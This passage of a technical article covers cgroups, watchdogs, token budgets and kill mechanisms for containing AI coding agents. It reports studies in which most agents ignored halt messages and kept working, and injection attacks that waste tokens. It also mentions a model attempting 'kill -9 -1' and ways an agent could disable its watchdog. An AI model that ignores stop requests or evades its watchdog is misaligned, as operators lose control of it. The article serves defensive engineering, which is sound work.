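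echo 0    > memory.swap.max
echo 1    > memory.oom.group
echo 256  > pids.max
echo "200000 100000"      > cpu.max
echo "8:16 wbps=10485760" > io.max
```

The loop enables the controllers from the top down because a group can enable for its children only the controllers that its parent has enabled for it. In the last line, `8:16` is the kernel's number for one disk, and the rate is 10 MB per second. The configuration leaves `memory.high` unset because no process here monitors that limit. It also omits the ten-minute deadline because no cgroup file can set one.

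The harness has its own group because, as Heo explains, a cgroup below the top level may not contain processes if it distributes resources like memory to its children. Separate groups also let the harness end a single command by writing to `cgroup.kill` in `call`. A supervisor outside the hierarchy can end the harness and all its commands together by writing to `cgroup.kill` in `agent`.

Limits at the same level may add up to more than the level above allows. Three tool calls could each have a 2 GB limit inside the 4 GB task. If all three grow toward 1.5 GB, the task reaches 4 GB before any call reaches its own limit, and the kernel's OOM killer picks a process inside the task to kill. If that process belongs to a call with `memory.oom.group` set, the kernel kills the whole call and the other two keep running.

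A supervisor can distinguish this case from an ordinary overrun by reading the killed call's `memory.events`. The `oom_kill` counter will have risen, but `oom`, which counts the times the group hit its own limit and could not free memory, will still be 0. The distinction matters to a model that reads the result because the killed command may not have caused the memory shortage.

A program with write access to its own group's limit files could raise its limits, although the limits on the groups above it would still apply. By default, it could also create any number of subgroups, nested to any depth. The files `cgroup.max.descendants` and `cgroup.max.depth` can cap their number and depth, respectively.

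On many machines, systemd manages these files. iximiuz Labs' tutorial *Controlling Process Resources with Linux Control Groups* recommends making all cgroup changes through systemd on such machines, so that two programs don't manage the same hierarchy. `systemd-run` starts a command in a new group, with limits set by properties such as `MemoryMax=2G` and `CPUQuota=200%`. A systemd slice is a parent group whose limits apply to the combined usage of everything inside it, as with the nested groups above.

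According to the tutorial, `docker run` has no flag for `memory.oom.group`, but putting the container in a slice gives access to such settings. The memory limit then has to be on the slice too, because if the container hits a limit of its own, the kernel ignores the `memory.oom.group` settings of the groups above it.

### What happens at 256 processes

In the earlier example with 5 MB processes that double every second, the test suite reaches 256 processes after eight seconds, using about 1.3 GB of memory. At the ninth second, all 256 call `fork` and every call fails with `EAGAIN`. The `max` counter in `pids.events` starts to increase, but no process has died.

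The result depends on how the program handles the error. A C program that ignores the result of `fork` retries immediately, so 256 processes keep looping and share the two cores that `cpu.max` allows. In Python, a failed `os.fork` raises an exception. If the program doesn't catch it, that process exits and frees a slot, which another process's `fork` then fills. The group stays near 256 processes, but their PIDs constantly change.

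In the meantime, a shell inside the group can't start `ps` to look for the problem or `pkill` to end it, because starting either takes a `fork`. The repair has to come from outside the group. The kernel notifies programs that watch `pids.events` when its counter changes, so a supervisor can wait for that notice and then write to `cgroup.kill`.

If no supervisor does this, the leak may eventually trigger a kill. If each process leaks another 0.1 MB per second after the doubling stops, the group grows by about 26 MB per second and reaches the 2 GB limit half a minute later, when each process holds 8 MB. With `memory.oom.group` set, the kernel kills all 256 processes. Without it, the kernel kills one, which frees 8 MB and one place under `pids.max`. A new process takes that place almost immediately, and the tree can stay at both limits until the deadline.

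A fork bomb that doesn't leak memory would never reach `memory.max`. The `pids.max` limit would only protect the rest of the machine from it, which is what that limit is for.

### Older limits on single processes

Unix had resource limits long before cgroups. A process can set them without special privilege, using the `setrlimit` system call or the shell's `ulimit` command. A child process inherits its parent's limits, and an unprivileged process can't raise a hard limit once it has lowered it.

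One of these limits, `RLIMIT_CPU`, caps the processor time of a process, and the kernel sends SIGKILL when the process reaches the ceiling. Others make requests fail instead. `RLIMIT_AS` caps the address space, which is the memory a process has reserved, whether or not it uses it. `RLIMIT_NOFILE` caps the number of files a process can have open, which no cgroup controller does.

`RLIMIT_AS` and `RLIMIT_CPU` are weak controls on process trees because each process gets the full allowance. With limits of 2 GB and 600 seconds, 256 processes can together reserve 512 GB of address space and use nearly 43 hours of processor time. Each child's processor time also starts from zero, so a program that keeps forking and exiting can run indefinitely without coming near the CPU limit.

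`RLIMIT_NPROC` limits how many processes a user can have, so on a laptop the agent's commands and the user's own programs would count toward the same limit. The kernel also exempts privileged processes from it. Per-process limits are still worth setting inside a cgroup, particularly for open files, but they can't limit a whole process tree.

### Disk space and GPU memory

No cgroup controller limits disk space. `io.max` limits only how fast a group writes, so it bounds the total only if the group also has a deadline. A group limited to 10 MB per second can write about 6 GB in ten minutes. Capping the space directly requires the file system. Ext4 and XFS can set quotas for a directory tree, and a write that would exceed the quota fails with an error.

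Another option is to give the command a scratch directory in tmpfs, a file system that Linux keeps in memory. The memory controller counts the files in it, so the 2 GB limit covers data and files together. But an OOM kill ends the processes without deleting their files, so it may free less memory than the kernel needs.

GPU memory has had a controller only since January 2025, when graphics changes from Dave Airlie added "dmem" (device memory) to Linux. Airlie hoped it would open up the use of cgroups for GPUs, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/core-api/cgroup.rst*. Lankhorst's code for the controller, in *kernel/cgroup*, uses the same kinds of limit as the memory controller. A supervisor writes a number of bytes to `dmem.max` for each region of device memory, such as the main memory of one graphics card. The kernel's manual lists no dmem counterpart to `memory.oom.group`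 or `memory.events`, so a supervisor should not count on a kill at this limit and has to read `dmem.current` at intervals to notice that a group is near it.

The limit also works only if the GPU's driver reports its memory to the controller. According to a driver developer's 2026 blog post, quoted by forum user Kazumara, AMD's amdgpu and Intel's xe drivers supported dmem, and the developer had submitted a patch for nouveau, the open driver for NVIDIA cards. NVIDIA's own proprietary kernel modules did not support it, which rules out this limit on much of the hardware used for machine learning. On those machines, an administrator can still use cgroups to allow or deny a group access to the GPU, by attaching a small program that the kernel runs whenever a process in the group tries to open a device file.

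Device memory and ordinary memory have separate limits by default, so a process tree at its 2 GB memory limit can hold additional GPU memory. In *cgroup/dmem*, Chanudet (2026) proposed letting an administrator also charge a device region to the memory controller, so that one limit covers both.

### Limits without cgroups

Creating cgroups requires root privileges or a part of the cgroup hierarchy that an administrator has delegated. A coding agent on a developer's laptop often has neither. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox that needs neither. It uses seccomp user notification, a kernel feature that pauses a process at chosen system calls until a supervisor outside the sandbox allows the call, denies it or carries it out itself.

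Sandlock uses this to replace several of the cgroup limits:

- For memory, the supervisor adds up the address space that the program requests, and terminates the process if the sum exceeds the limit.
- For processes, it keeps a count at every `fork` and similar call, and returns `EAGAIN` above the limit. Unlike `pids.max`, the count leaves out threads.
- For processor time, it pauses and resumes the command's process group with the signals SIGSTOP and SIGCONT, so that the command runs for only part of each interval.
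- For open files, it sets the ordinary `RLIMIT_NOFILE`.

Wang and Zheng tested two of these caps as part of ten checks on the whole sandbox. With a limit of four processes, a further `fork` failed with `EAGAIN`. With a limit of 64 MB, a process that tried to allocate more was terminated. The caps worked in these simple cases, but none of the checks included a program that tried to get around them.

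The paper's limits depend on intercepting system calls, while a cgroup limit applies inside the kernel when it allocates memory. Some memory growth, notably that of the main thread's stack, involves no intercepted call. Wang and Zheng conclude that their limits are enough for buggy code that allocates too much by accident. They consider cgroups stronger against a hostile program that tries to exhaust the kernel's own memory through unusual system calls, and they put deliberate exhaustion of global kernel resources outside their threat model.

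Counting address space can also end a program that is using very little real memory. Some language runtimes reserve many gigabytes that they never touch, which would put them over a 2 GB cap. Wang and Zheng note that `RLIMIT_AS` is a simpler, kernel-enforced cap on address space, but they count in the supervisor so that it can also show the program a matching figure for the machine's total memory.

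The processor limit looks like the weakest. It applies to a process group, which a process can leave by calling `setpgid` or `setsid`. The paper does not list either among the calls the supervisor intercepts, so unless Sandlock's filter blocks them in some other way, a process that left the group would run at full speed.

These limits are a reasonable fallback when the harness can't get a cgroup. If a cgroup is available, the harness should apply Sandlock's file and network rules inside it, because the two don't conflict.

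### Tokens, money and remote calls

An agent can also run up a large bill while using almost none of the local machine's resources. Most of the work happens on the model provider's servers, which charge by the token, a word or word fragment that the model reads or writes. While the model computes, the harness waits for a reply and uses hardly any processor time. The kernel handles a request that costs several dollars as a few hundred kilobytes of encrypted network traffic. A loop of such requests could run for days without reaching any of the limits described so far.

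The agent also cannot be relied on to stop by itself. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that untrusted input can corrupt an agent's judgement of when it is finished.

A token limit therefore has to sit at a point that every request passes through. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe such a system, BA-Agent, in which a gateway holds the credentials for the model and the tools and forwards all calls. The gateway handles each model call in four steps:

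1. It reserves the most that the call could use, which is the length of the input plus the maximum allowed output. If the remaining budget doesn't cover this, the call does not go out.
2. It records the call and sends it.
3. It settles the account with the number of tokens actually used, and returns the rest of the reservation to the budget. Failed calls count too.
4. It checks the result and any side effects, and only then releases the result to the agent.

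At every moment the following sum has to hold:

```
H = S + P + A_node + A_ordinary + A_recovery
```

`H` is the cap for the whole run, `S` is what the run has spent, and `P` is what it has reserved for calls still in progress. The other three terms are unspent tokens: those assigned to particular subtasks, those not yet assigned, and those set aside for recovery. Since none of the terms can be negative, `S` can't exceed `H`. This guarantee holds only if no call uses more than its reservation. If a provider's usage record shows that one did, BA-Agent ends the run.

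Before the run, a trusted program called the host, rather than the agent, breaks the task into a fixed graph of subtasks and gives each subtask a token budget once. Retrying, replanning or restarting the agent under a new name does not renew it. The host calculates the budget from what earlier, harmless runs needed, which is slightly more than the tokens they used because the gateway reserves tokens before each call. Suppose a subtask made three calls that used 10,000, 12,000 and 9,000 tokens, and the gateway had to reserve 13,000 for the last one. The subtask used 31,000 tokens but needed a budget of 35,000, the 22,000 used by the first two calls plus the 13,000 reserved for the third. Chen and colleagues take a high value from the distribution of such figures, correct it using runs left out of the estimate, and add a margin.

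The host freezes a subtask when it uses up its budget or when the gateway detects that it is looping without progress. The host may then try to resume the subtask from the last state the host verified, using tokens from the recovery pool. All subtasks share that pool, nothing refills it, and each run allows a fixed number of recovery attempts.

Chen and colleagues compared BA-Agent with a baseline agent that had the same task graph but no budgets or gateway controls. They tested both on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in areas such as airlines and telecoms. Without an attack, the budgets did little harm. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents solved 76% of the tasks, and BA-Agent used 0.2% more tokens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, BA-Agent solved 86% and the baseline 83%, and BA-Agent used 1.4% fewer tokens.

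They then simulated three attacks that waste tokens through the tools' replies. At the highest intensity, with Qwen, the results were:

| Attack | Tokens, baseline | Tokens, BA-Agent | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four insertions of 128 KiB that stay in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | 43%, against 57% for the baseline |
| One tool reply padded with 512 KiB of text | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 percentage points below the baseline |
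| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 48%, against 43% for the baseline |

The large saving came in the padded-reply case, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the budgets. The gateway also limits the size of tool results, and a harness that only cut off long replies would presumably avoid much of the same waste. The experiment did not test such a harness as a baseline, or one with a single flat token cap. Against repeated errors, the full system saved only 5%.

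The test without recovery is more informative about kill switches in general. When Chen and colleagues removed the recovery pool, task success across all intensities fell from 58% to 21% under the persistent insertions, from 64% to 23% under padded replies, and from 55% to 31% under false errors. A budget that only cuts the agent off would have limited resource use, but most tasks would have failed.

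This design suits coding agents less well than customer service agents. The host needs to know the subtasks in advance and check each one against a trusted record, such as an order database, and few open-ended programming tasks allow that. The reservation scheme doesn't need the task graph, though, so a harness could apply it to a whole run with a single cap. The harness would also have to block other routes to paid services, because the gateway can't count the tokens used if a shell command finds an API key and calls the provider directly.

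Ending a run also requires coordination between the gateway and the cgroup. The agent's local processes keep running after the gateway refuses further calls, so the gateway should notify the supervisor, which can then kill their cgroup. Killing the local processes does not recall a request already sent, and the provider may finish computing the answer and charge for it even though no process remains to receive it. BA-Agent therefore keeps the reservation until it has established what the call used.

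## Who decides when to kill, and what if the watchdog fails?

Suppose the test suite deadlocks three minutes into its run, with every worker waiting for another. It exceeds none of its cgroup limits and could hang for weeks, so the watchdog has to kill it. The watchdog can be part of the supervisor or a separate process.

### Five kinds of watchdog

| Watchdog | It acts when | Failures it catches | Failures it misses | Healthy runs it can end |
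|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total deadline | A fixed time has passed since the start | Anything that doesn't finish | Damage done before the deadline | Slow but correct runs, such as a first build with an empty cache |
| Idle timeout | The command has printed nothing for a set time | Deadlocks, programs waiting for input | Loops that keep printing | Quiet compilers, one long test |
| Heartbeat | An expected message is late | Crashes and hangs in the program that sends it | A stuck task beside a thread that still sends | Runs short of processor time or on a poor network |
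| Renewable lease | Permission to act runs out | Lost contact with the controller | A faulty run that the controller keeps renewing | Every run, if the controller is down |
| Pressure monitor | Processes spend too long waiting for memory, processor time or disk | Thrashing | Sleeping programs, and leaks while memory is plentiful | Heavy jobs that would have recovered |

A total deadline is the only one of these that bounds the length of every run. With systemd, one command can set the test suite's deadline and its main limits:

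```sh
systemd-run --wait \
  -p RuntimeMaxSec=600 -p TimeoutStopSec=5 \
  -p MemoryMax=2G -p TasksMax=256 \
  pytest
```

`RuntimeMaxSec` is the deadline in seconds, and `TimeoutStopSec` is the time the suite gets to shut down. According to systemd's manual, the deadline has no effect on services of type `oneshot`, and a service of type `notify` can send messages that extend it. An untrusted command shouldn't be able to extend its own deadline, so a harness should avoid `notify`. The command above uses neither type.

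With only this deadline, the deadlocked suite would sit idle for seven minutes. A two-minute idle timeout would end it at about minute five, but would also end a healthy suite with one test that runs silently for three minutes. Idle timeouts also depend on how the watchdog measures time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run agents in the background under a daemon. According to CometixSpace's *claude-code v2.1.142*, a repost of its release notes, background sessions used to disappear after a Mac had been asleep, and Anthropic fixed this by having the daemon detect clock jumps instead of counting them as idle time. On Linux, a supervisor can avoid the problem by using `CLOCK_MONOTONIC`, which doesn't advance while the machine is suspended.

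A heartbeat requires the monitored program to cooperate. Under systemd's `WatchdogSec` setting, a service must send a message at regular intervals, and systemd ends the service if one is late. An ordinary shell command sends no such messages, so heartbeats are more useful for monitoring the harness or the supervisor than a test suite. By default, systemd accepts heartbeats only from the service's main process. If an administrator changes this to `all`, any process in the cgroup can send the heartbeats that make the service appear healthy.

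*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting the state of agents, similarly doesn't count messages that other components send about an agent as that agent's heartbeats. Each agent declares its own heartbeat interval, and the server marks it unreachable after 2.5 intervals of silence, which is 75 seconds for a 30-second interval. If one heartbeat gets lost, the next is due 60 seconds after the last one received, which leaves 15 seconds for network delays. A shorter timeout would detect a crash sooner but mark more healthy agents as unreachable. The protocol only reports the silence, so another program still has to decide whether to kill the agent.

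A lease reverses the default. The controller grants permission for a limited time, and when contact breaks, the permission simply runs out. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes such a scheme for agents on supercomputers. A node calculates when its lease ends as follows:

```
expiry = time the node sent its heartbeat + lease duration - margin
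```

Suppose the lease duration is 30 seconds and the margin is 2 seconds. The node stops relying on the lease 28 seconds after it sent the heartbeat. The coordinator counts its 30 seconds from when it received that heartbeat, which is slightly later. The node therefore always gives up the lease before the coordinator treats it as expired. An expired lease doesn't end any process in this scheme. The node may still take reversible actions, but it refuses irreversible ones. *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, also applies leases to restarts. If a crashed agent restarts and presents an expired lease, the root agent rejects its command and the agent has to request a new lease.

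### How far memory grows before the watchdog reacts

A watchdog that reacts late lets a runaway program go past the intended limit:

```
overshoot = growth rate × reaction delay
```

Researchers have measured memory growth of 3 GB per second. At that rate, a watchdog that checks once a second could find the test suite at 1.9 GB on one check and 4.9 GB on the next, so no threshold would let it hold the suite to 2 GB. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, the suite could grow by only 150 MB before the watchdog acted, so a threshold of 1.85 GB would work. The kernel checks `memory.max` when it allocates memory, so that limit doesn't have this delay, and a watchdog should supplement it rather than replace it.

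Linux offers a faster signal than reading memory use at intervals. Pressure stall information (PSI), which Weiner (2018), in *PSI*, documents, measures how much time processes lose waiting for memory, processor time or disk. The `some` figure is the share of time in which at least one process was stalled, and `full` is the share in which all non-idle processes were stalled at once. Each cgroup has its own pressure files. A supervisor can write a line such as this to the group's `memory.pressure` file:

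```
full 100000 500000
```

The kernel then wakes the supervisor when full stalls add up to 100 milliseconds within a 500-millisecond window. During a stall, the kernel updates its measurement ten times per window, so the shortest permitted window, 500 milliseconds, gives an update every 50 milliseconds. An unprivileged supervisor can only use windows that are multiples of two seconds, so its updates come at least 200 milliseconds apart. In 200 milliseconds, a group growing at 3 GB per second adds 600 MB. The stall time also has to reach the threshold before the trigger fires, though the group grows more slowly while its processes are waiting for memory.

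PSI measures how long tasks wait for memory rather than how much they use. On a machine with 200 GB free, a leak in an unlimited group causes no memory pressure until most of that is gone. PSI therefore works well with `memory.high`, which slows the group at a threshold the supervisor has chosen and so produces pressure there. The supervisor can then kill a leaking group that would otherwise run slowly below `memory.max` until the deadline.

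Facebook built its oomd program on PSI because the kernel's OOM killer sometimes acted only after a machine had entered a livelock, in which it is busy but makes no progress. Facebook's *Open-sourcing oomd, a new approach to handling OOMs* reports that 30-minute livelocks disappeared, but doesn't give a figure for how often oomd killed something that would have recovered.

Systemd includes its own version, systemd-oomd, which checks pressure periodically and sends SIGKILL to every process in the cgroup it selects. By default, according to *oomd.conf(5)*, it acts when a group has been above 60% full memory pressure, averaged over ten seconds, for more than 30 seconds. A leak of 3 GB per second would add 90 GB in 30 seconds if nothing else stopped it, so these defaults suit severe, sustained slowdowns rather than sudden growth. Version 261 added rules that can kill a unit's whole group as soon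 as pressure passes a threshold. With the older settings, enabling killing on a unit makes only the groups below it candidates, so enabling it on the test suite's own group would not end the suite.

Pressure monitors also work better with swap. According to the systemd-oomd manual page, a machine without swap can lock up before the monitor responds. The test suite's group has no swap, so a pressure monitor has little time to act there. The quick OOM kill is probably better for a short-lived command, with pressure monitoring kept for the machine as a whole.

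A watchdog with badly chosen thresholds can kill healthy programs. The change note for AlmaLinux's *10-oomd-per-slice-defaults.conf* says its maintainers dropped a rule based on swap use because the default swap space was much smaller than the rule assumed, and systemd-oomd frequently killed GNOME, the user's entire desktop.

### The request, the grace period and SIGKILL

After the watchdog decides to act, the tree still has to shut down. For a watchdog that checks at intervals, the longest this can take is:

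```
worst-case time to stop = polling interval + grace period + teardown
```

Teardown is the time the kernel needs to end the processes and free their memory. With a check every second, a five-second grace period and half a second of teardown, the total is 6.5 seconds. Systemd's default grace period is 90 seconds, according to the manual for its main configuration file, and would bring the total to 91.5 seconds. In a heartbeat system, the silence timeout replaces the polling interval, so all of ASP's 75 seconds would count toward the total.

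At the ten-minute deadline, a supervisor would typically do the following:

1. It sends SIGTERM to the processes in the test suite's cgroup. `cgroup.kill` can send only SIGKILL, so the supervisor has to signal them one at a time. Missing a newly forked process does no lasting harm, because step 3 will kill it.
2. It waits up to five seconds for the group's `populated` field to reach 0.
3. If any process remains, it writes a 1 to `cgroup.kill`.
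4. It waits for `populated` to reach 0 and removes the group.

The grace period leaves time for clean-up and lets a test runner print the results it has so far, which may be the most useful thing the model gets from a failed run. The period has to be long enough for the clean-up to finish. Anthropic fixed a bug in which Claude Code killed its SessionEnd hooks (commands that run when a session closes) after 1.5 seconds, even if the user had configured a longer timeout.

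The argument against a grace period is that the runaway program keeps running. Without a hard limit, a program whose memory use grows by 3 GB per second takes another 15 GB during a five-second grace period. A hostile program also gets a warning and time to send data out or delete traces. Some grace periods aren't fixed. A `notify` service under systemd can extend its own stop timeout, and systemd-oomd can wait for clean-up hooks before it kills, though by default it doesn't.

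The reason for a kill is a good guide to how to carry it out. A suite that reaches its deadline is rarely doing harm, so it can usually be given five seconds to exit. A tree that is at its process limit or causing severe pressure should get SIGKILL immediately. A program that misses a heartbeat is probably stuck, and someone will want to know why. Systemd therefore sends SIGABRT by default, which normally makes the program save an image of its memory for debugging, and follows with SIGKILL if the program doesn't exit in time.

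### Do agents obey a request to stop?

The harness or a remote server can also ask the model itself to stop. Munirathinam (2026) tested this in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* with a standard text message called the Recuse Signal. Its `halt` version tells the agent to issue no further commands, report what it has done and return control to its operator.

In the first mid-task experiment, Munirathinam gave agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the harmless job of checking a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes over SSH (a protocol for logging in to remote machines). After the first or second command, he appended the halt to the command's output in 20 trials and inserted it into the conversation as a message in another 20. A further 20 trials had no halt.

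None of the 40 agents told to stop did so. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the job. Where the instruction appeared affected only whether they mentioned it. All 20 agents that received it in the conversation mentioned it, while none of the 20 that received it in the output did. Many finished the work before reporting that someone had asked them to stop.

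This result did not hold for every model. When Munirathinam repeated the output version, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. The same kind of signal worked better before a task began. Four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials when a notice at login denied access to automated agents.

He then moved the stop into the harness, where an interceptor scanned each tool result for the halt text and ended the agent's loop when the text appeared. Across six models on a simulated task, the interceptor stopped 120 of 120 runs, compared with 28 of 120 when the model decided whether to stop. It never fired in 60 runs without the halt text.

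As Munirathinam acknowledges, the 120 out of 120 shows that the code worked, since a loop that ends on a fixed string can't continue after it. The 28 out of 120 is more informative, but it comes from small samples, and most of the models are old by late 2026. Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28 stops, and none of the other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped more than 5 times in 20. Continuing also caused no harm in these tasks, so agents might respond differently if the halt gave a serious reason.

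A more basic limit for process trees is that the interceptor acts only when a tool returns a result. If the test suite deadlocks, there is no result to scan. The interceptor can end the agent's loop between commands, but a watchdog still has to end a command that hangs.

### When the supervisor dies first

A deadline that exists only as a timer in the supervisor disappears if the supervisor crashes. If the kernel OOM-kills the harness in minute four, the test suite becomes an orphan and no process remains to end it at minute ten.

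Linux's older remedy is the parent-death signal. A process calls `prctl` with the option `PR_SET_PDEATHSIG`, and the kernel sends it a chosen signal, such as SIGKILL, when its parent dies. A launcher can make this call just before it uses `exec` to become the test suite. Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_PDEATHSIG(2const)* (2026) documents several gaps:

- The setting does not pass to children created with `fork`, so it covers the suite's first process but none of its workers.
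- The kernel clears it when a process changes its effective user or group ID, or runs a program that carries extra privileges. A launcher that makes the call as root and then switches to an unprivileged user loses the protection.
- The "parent" is the *thread* that created the process. If a harness starts commands from a pool of threads and one thread exits, the kernel kills that thread's healthy commands.
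- If the parent is already dead when the launcher makes the call, no signal comes. The launcher has to check afterwards that its parent is still the one it expects.

The command can also turn the signal off by making the same call with a zero. In 2017 Billeter proposed a version that children would inherit, so that it could kill a whole subtree. Torvalds, who leads Linux development, replied in the thread *[PATCH] prctl* (2017) that the existing signal had caused problems and that he was "not entirely convinced" about adding to it.

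### A child that dies when its handle closes

In February 2026, Brauner, who also wrote `cgroup.kill`, complained that the parent-death signal "gets reset by all kinds of crap" and proposed another approach, a `clone3` flag called `CLONE_PIDFD_AUTOKILL` (Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC v3 0/4] pidfd*). With this flag, the kernel sends the child SIGKILL when the last copy of the pidfd returned by `clone3` closes. The kernel closes all of a process's open files when the process dies, so a crashed supervisor triggers the kill without running any code.

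Only the handle from `clone3` has this effect. Another program can open its own pidfd to monitor the child, and that pidfd neither keeps the child alive nor kills it when closed. But if a harness forks a helper that inherits a copy of the `clone3` handle, the child survives the harness until the helper exits or closes that copy.

Torvalds objected to how the flag would interact with setuid programs, writing that if he had understood it correctly, "this is completely broken" (Corbet, 2026, *As ye clone(), so shall ye AUTOREAP*). Setuid programs run with the privileges of their owner rather than those of the user who starts them. `passwd`, for example, runs as root so that it can change a user's password. An unprivileged user normally can't send SIGKILL to such a program. With the new flag, the user could start one and kill it by closing the handle in the middle of a sensitive operation, which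 might leave the system in a state that an attacker could exploit.

Brauner agreed that this changed the kernel's security model, but he wanted a kill that no later change of privileges could cancel. Horn, another kernel developer, doubted that the change was very serious, since users already had other ways to kill setuid programs. He suggested limiting the flag to processes with the "no new privileges" setting, which stops a process from gaining privileges by running a setuid program. Kernel developer Ts'o proposed sending SIGHUP and SIGTERM first, with delays, so that a privileged program could clean up. The final version does not include this grace period, which would have delayed the kill and had the same drawbacks as any other.

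Brauner used Horn's idea in his fourth version, which applied "no new privileges" automatically. The fifth, Brauner, in *[PATCH v5 0/6] pidfd*, moved the setting to a separate flag, `CLONE_NNP`. A caller must now either use `CLONE_NNP` or hold the administrator capability `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. Horn approved this model, and Torvalds merged it for Linux 7.1 on 13 April 2026 (Torvalds (2026), in *Merge tag 'vfs-7.1-rc1.pidfs'*). The restriction does little harm in a sandbox, although commands inside it can't use `sudo`.

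The flag also requires `CLONE_AUTOREAP`, which makes the kernel remove a dead child's process entry automatically, since a supervisor crash may leave no parent to collect it. Because of this automatic removal, the supervisor can't use the ordinary `wait` calls to learn how the command ended. It should read the exit status through the pidfd instead, according to Brauner (2026), in *[GIT PULL 10/12 for v7.1] vfs pidfs*.

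Like the parent-death signal, the new flag kills only one process. In Brauner's *[PATCH v5 3/6] pidfd*, closing the handle makes the kernel look up a single child and send it SIGKILL. If that child is the shell that started pytest, the shell dies but pytest and all its workers keep running.

Adding a PID namespace closes it. If the supervisor creates the child as process 1 of a new namespace, the kernel's kill of that one process sets off the namespace's own rule, and every other member dies too. A supervisor on Linux 7.1 could request all of this in one call:

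```c
struct clone_args args = {
    .flags  = CLONE_PIDFD | CLONE_PIDFD_AUTOKILL | CLONE_AUTOREAP
            | CLONE_NNP | CLONE_NEWPID | CLONE_INTO_CGROUP,
    .pidfd  = (uintptr_t)&handle,
    .cgroup = cgroup_fd,
};
```

`CLONE_NEWPID` creates the namespace and needs the usual privileges. If the supervisor crashes, the kernel should close the handle and send SIGKILL to process 1, which empties the namespace. On older kernels, a small trusted process 1 can get a similar result by holding one end of a pipe and exiting when the supervisor's end closes.

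Killing the process tree when the supervisor's handle closes works if the supervisor dies, but not if it hangs. A hung supervisor keeps the handle open, so the tree can run past its deadline. A heartbeat can prevent this. If the supervisor runs under systemd with `WatchdogSec=30` and sends no heartbeat for 30 seconds, systemd terminates it, which closes the handle and kills the tree.

### Where to put the watchdog

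The watchdog should run outside the process tree it monitors. If it were in the test suite's cgroup, it would be killed along with the suite and subject to the same limits. It couldn't start a helper program once the cgroup reached its 256-process limit, and it would be throttled whenever the cgroup used up its `cpu.max` quota.

The agent should also be unable to kill or alter the watchdog. If the watchdog runs under the same user ID as the agent's commands and shares their PID namespace, a command like the `kill -9 -1` that OpenAI's model attempted would kill it too. A separate user ID prevents this. The agent should have no write access to the watchdog's program, configuration, saved state or cgroup files, because changing a deadline from 600 to 600,000 seconds disables the watchdog as effectively as killing it.

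A watchdog needs memory even when the machine has none to spare. oomd's *production_setup.md* recommends running oomd in a protected cgroup and using `memory.min` to set aside a minimum amount of memory that the kernel won't reclaim for other groups. systemd's service file reserves 64 MB for systemd-oomd and sets its `OOMScoreAdjust` to -900, which makes it one of the last processes the kernel's OOM killer would choose.

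Something also has to monitor the watchdog. Systemd can restart a supervisor that crashes or misses its heartbeats, and the new supervisor should first kill any cgroups that the previous one left behind. The restart setting, `Restart=on-failure`, is wrong for the test suite, because systemd counts running past the deadline as a failure and by default would start the suite again 100 milliseconds later.

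If systemd itself hangs, a hardware watchdog can reboot the machine. Many servers have one, a timer that triggers a reboot unless software resets it regularly. If an administrator sets `RuntimeWatchdogSec=30`, systemd resets the timer at least every 15 seconds, and the machine reboots if 30 seconds pass without a reset. The setting is off by default. A reboot ends every process tree on the machine, including the healthy ones, so it should be the last resort.

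Some failures still need a person to step in. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes an agent-run camera for recording fruit flies as they develop. While the system was being built, someone stopped a live-stream service that the image capture happened to depend on. Nothing restarted the capture, and the project lost 51 hours of data before anyone noticed. The builders then gave the capture its own supervisor and had the device send the researcher a regular "still operating" message. If the message doesn't arrive, the researcher knows something has failed, even if the agent is disconnected and can't report it.

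Designers can also choose what happens if no one repairs the watchdog. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a gate that holds an agent's action until someone approves it, with a watchdog that rejects the action after a time limit. If that watchdog crashes, the action stays blocked, which engineers call failing closed. An ordinary timer fails open, because a running process needs no approval to continue. Kill-on-close makes a process tree fail closed when its supervisor dies.

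### Two ways Claude Code's daemon failed

Claude Code's release notes from the summer of 2026 describe watchdog failures in both directions, including a fault that killed agents it should have left running. According to Anthropic, the background daemon on Linux killed itself and every running agent about every 50 seconds after an unclean shutdown left a corrupted worker record. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.199, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.199 Major Updates* (2026) covered in early July.

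The cause of the 50-second cycle isn't in the notes, but each new daemon probably read the same bad record and failed the same way. Restarting a supervisor doesn't repair its saved state, so the supervisor should check each record separately and set aside any it can't read. A restart limit might not have helped either. By default, systemd blocks a service that starts more than five times in ten seconds, and a service that fails every 50 seconds restarts far less often than that.

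The other fault let agents return after a user had stopped them. If a user ran `claude stop` while the daemon was restarting the same agent, the restart silently undid the stop. Anthropic's *claude-code v2.1.191*, from June, had already fixed a related fault that left background agents "resurrecting after being stopped". Another release fixed sessions that re-ran a turn the user had cancelled when the daemon replaced a stalled process (Anthropic).

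A watchdog that restarts stalled agents can't tell from a missing process alone whether the agent crashed or a user stopped it. So the supervisor should record the stop before it kills anything, and every piece of code that can start the agent should check that record. Version 2.1.199 no longer restarts an agent that a user has stopped.

A stop command can also fail because it depends on the daemon. Anthropic's *v2.1.203*, released on 7 July, fixed sessions that became permanently unresponsive to stop requests when the daemon's session token went stale. It also fixed a bug in which a failed automatic upgrade of the daemon silently killed every background session. The release notes don't include the number of users affected by these faults. An operator with access to the agents' cgroups can kill the agents without a token by first stopping the daemon, so that it can't restart anything, and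 then writing to `cgroup.kill`.

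## How short-lived can an agent's processes be?

A harness can start a new process tree for every tool call, or keep one tree for a whole task, a session of several tasks, or the agent's lifetime. The choice determines what one command can leave behind for the next and how much work a kill destroys.

| One tree per | What later commands inherit | What a kill loses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Files only | One command |
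| Task | Files, running services, shell variables, loaded programs | All running work on the task |
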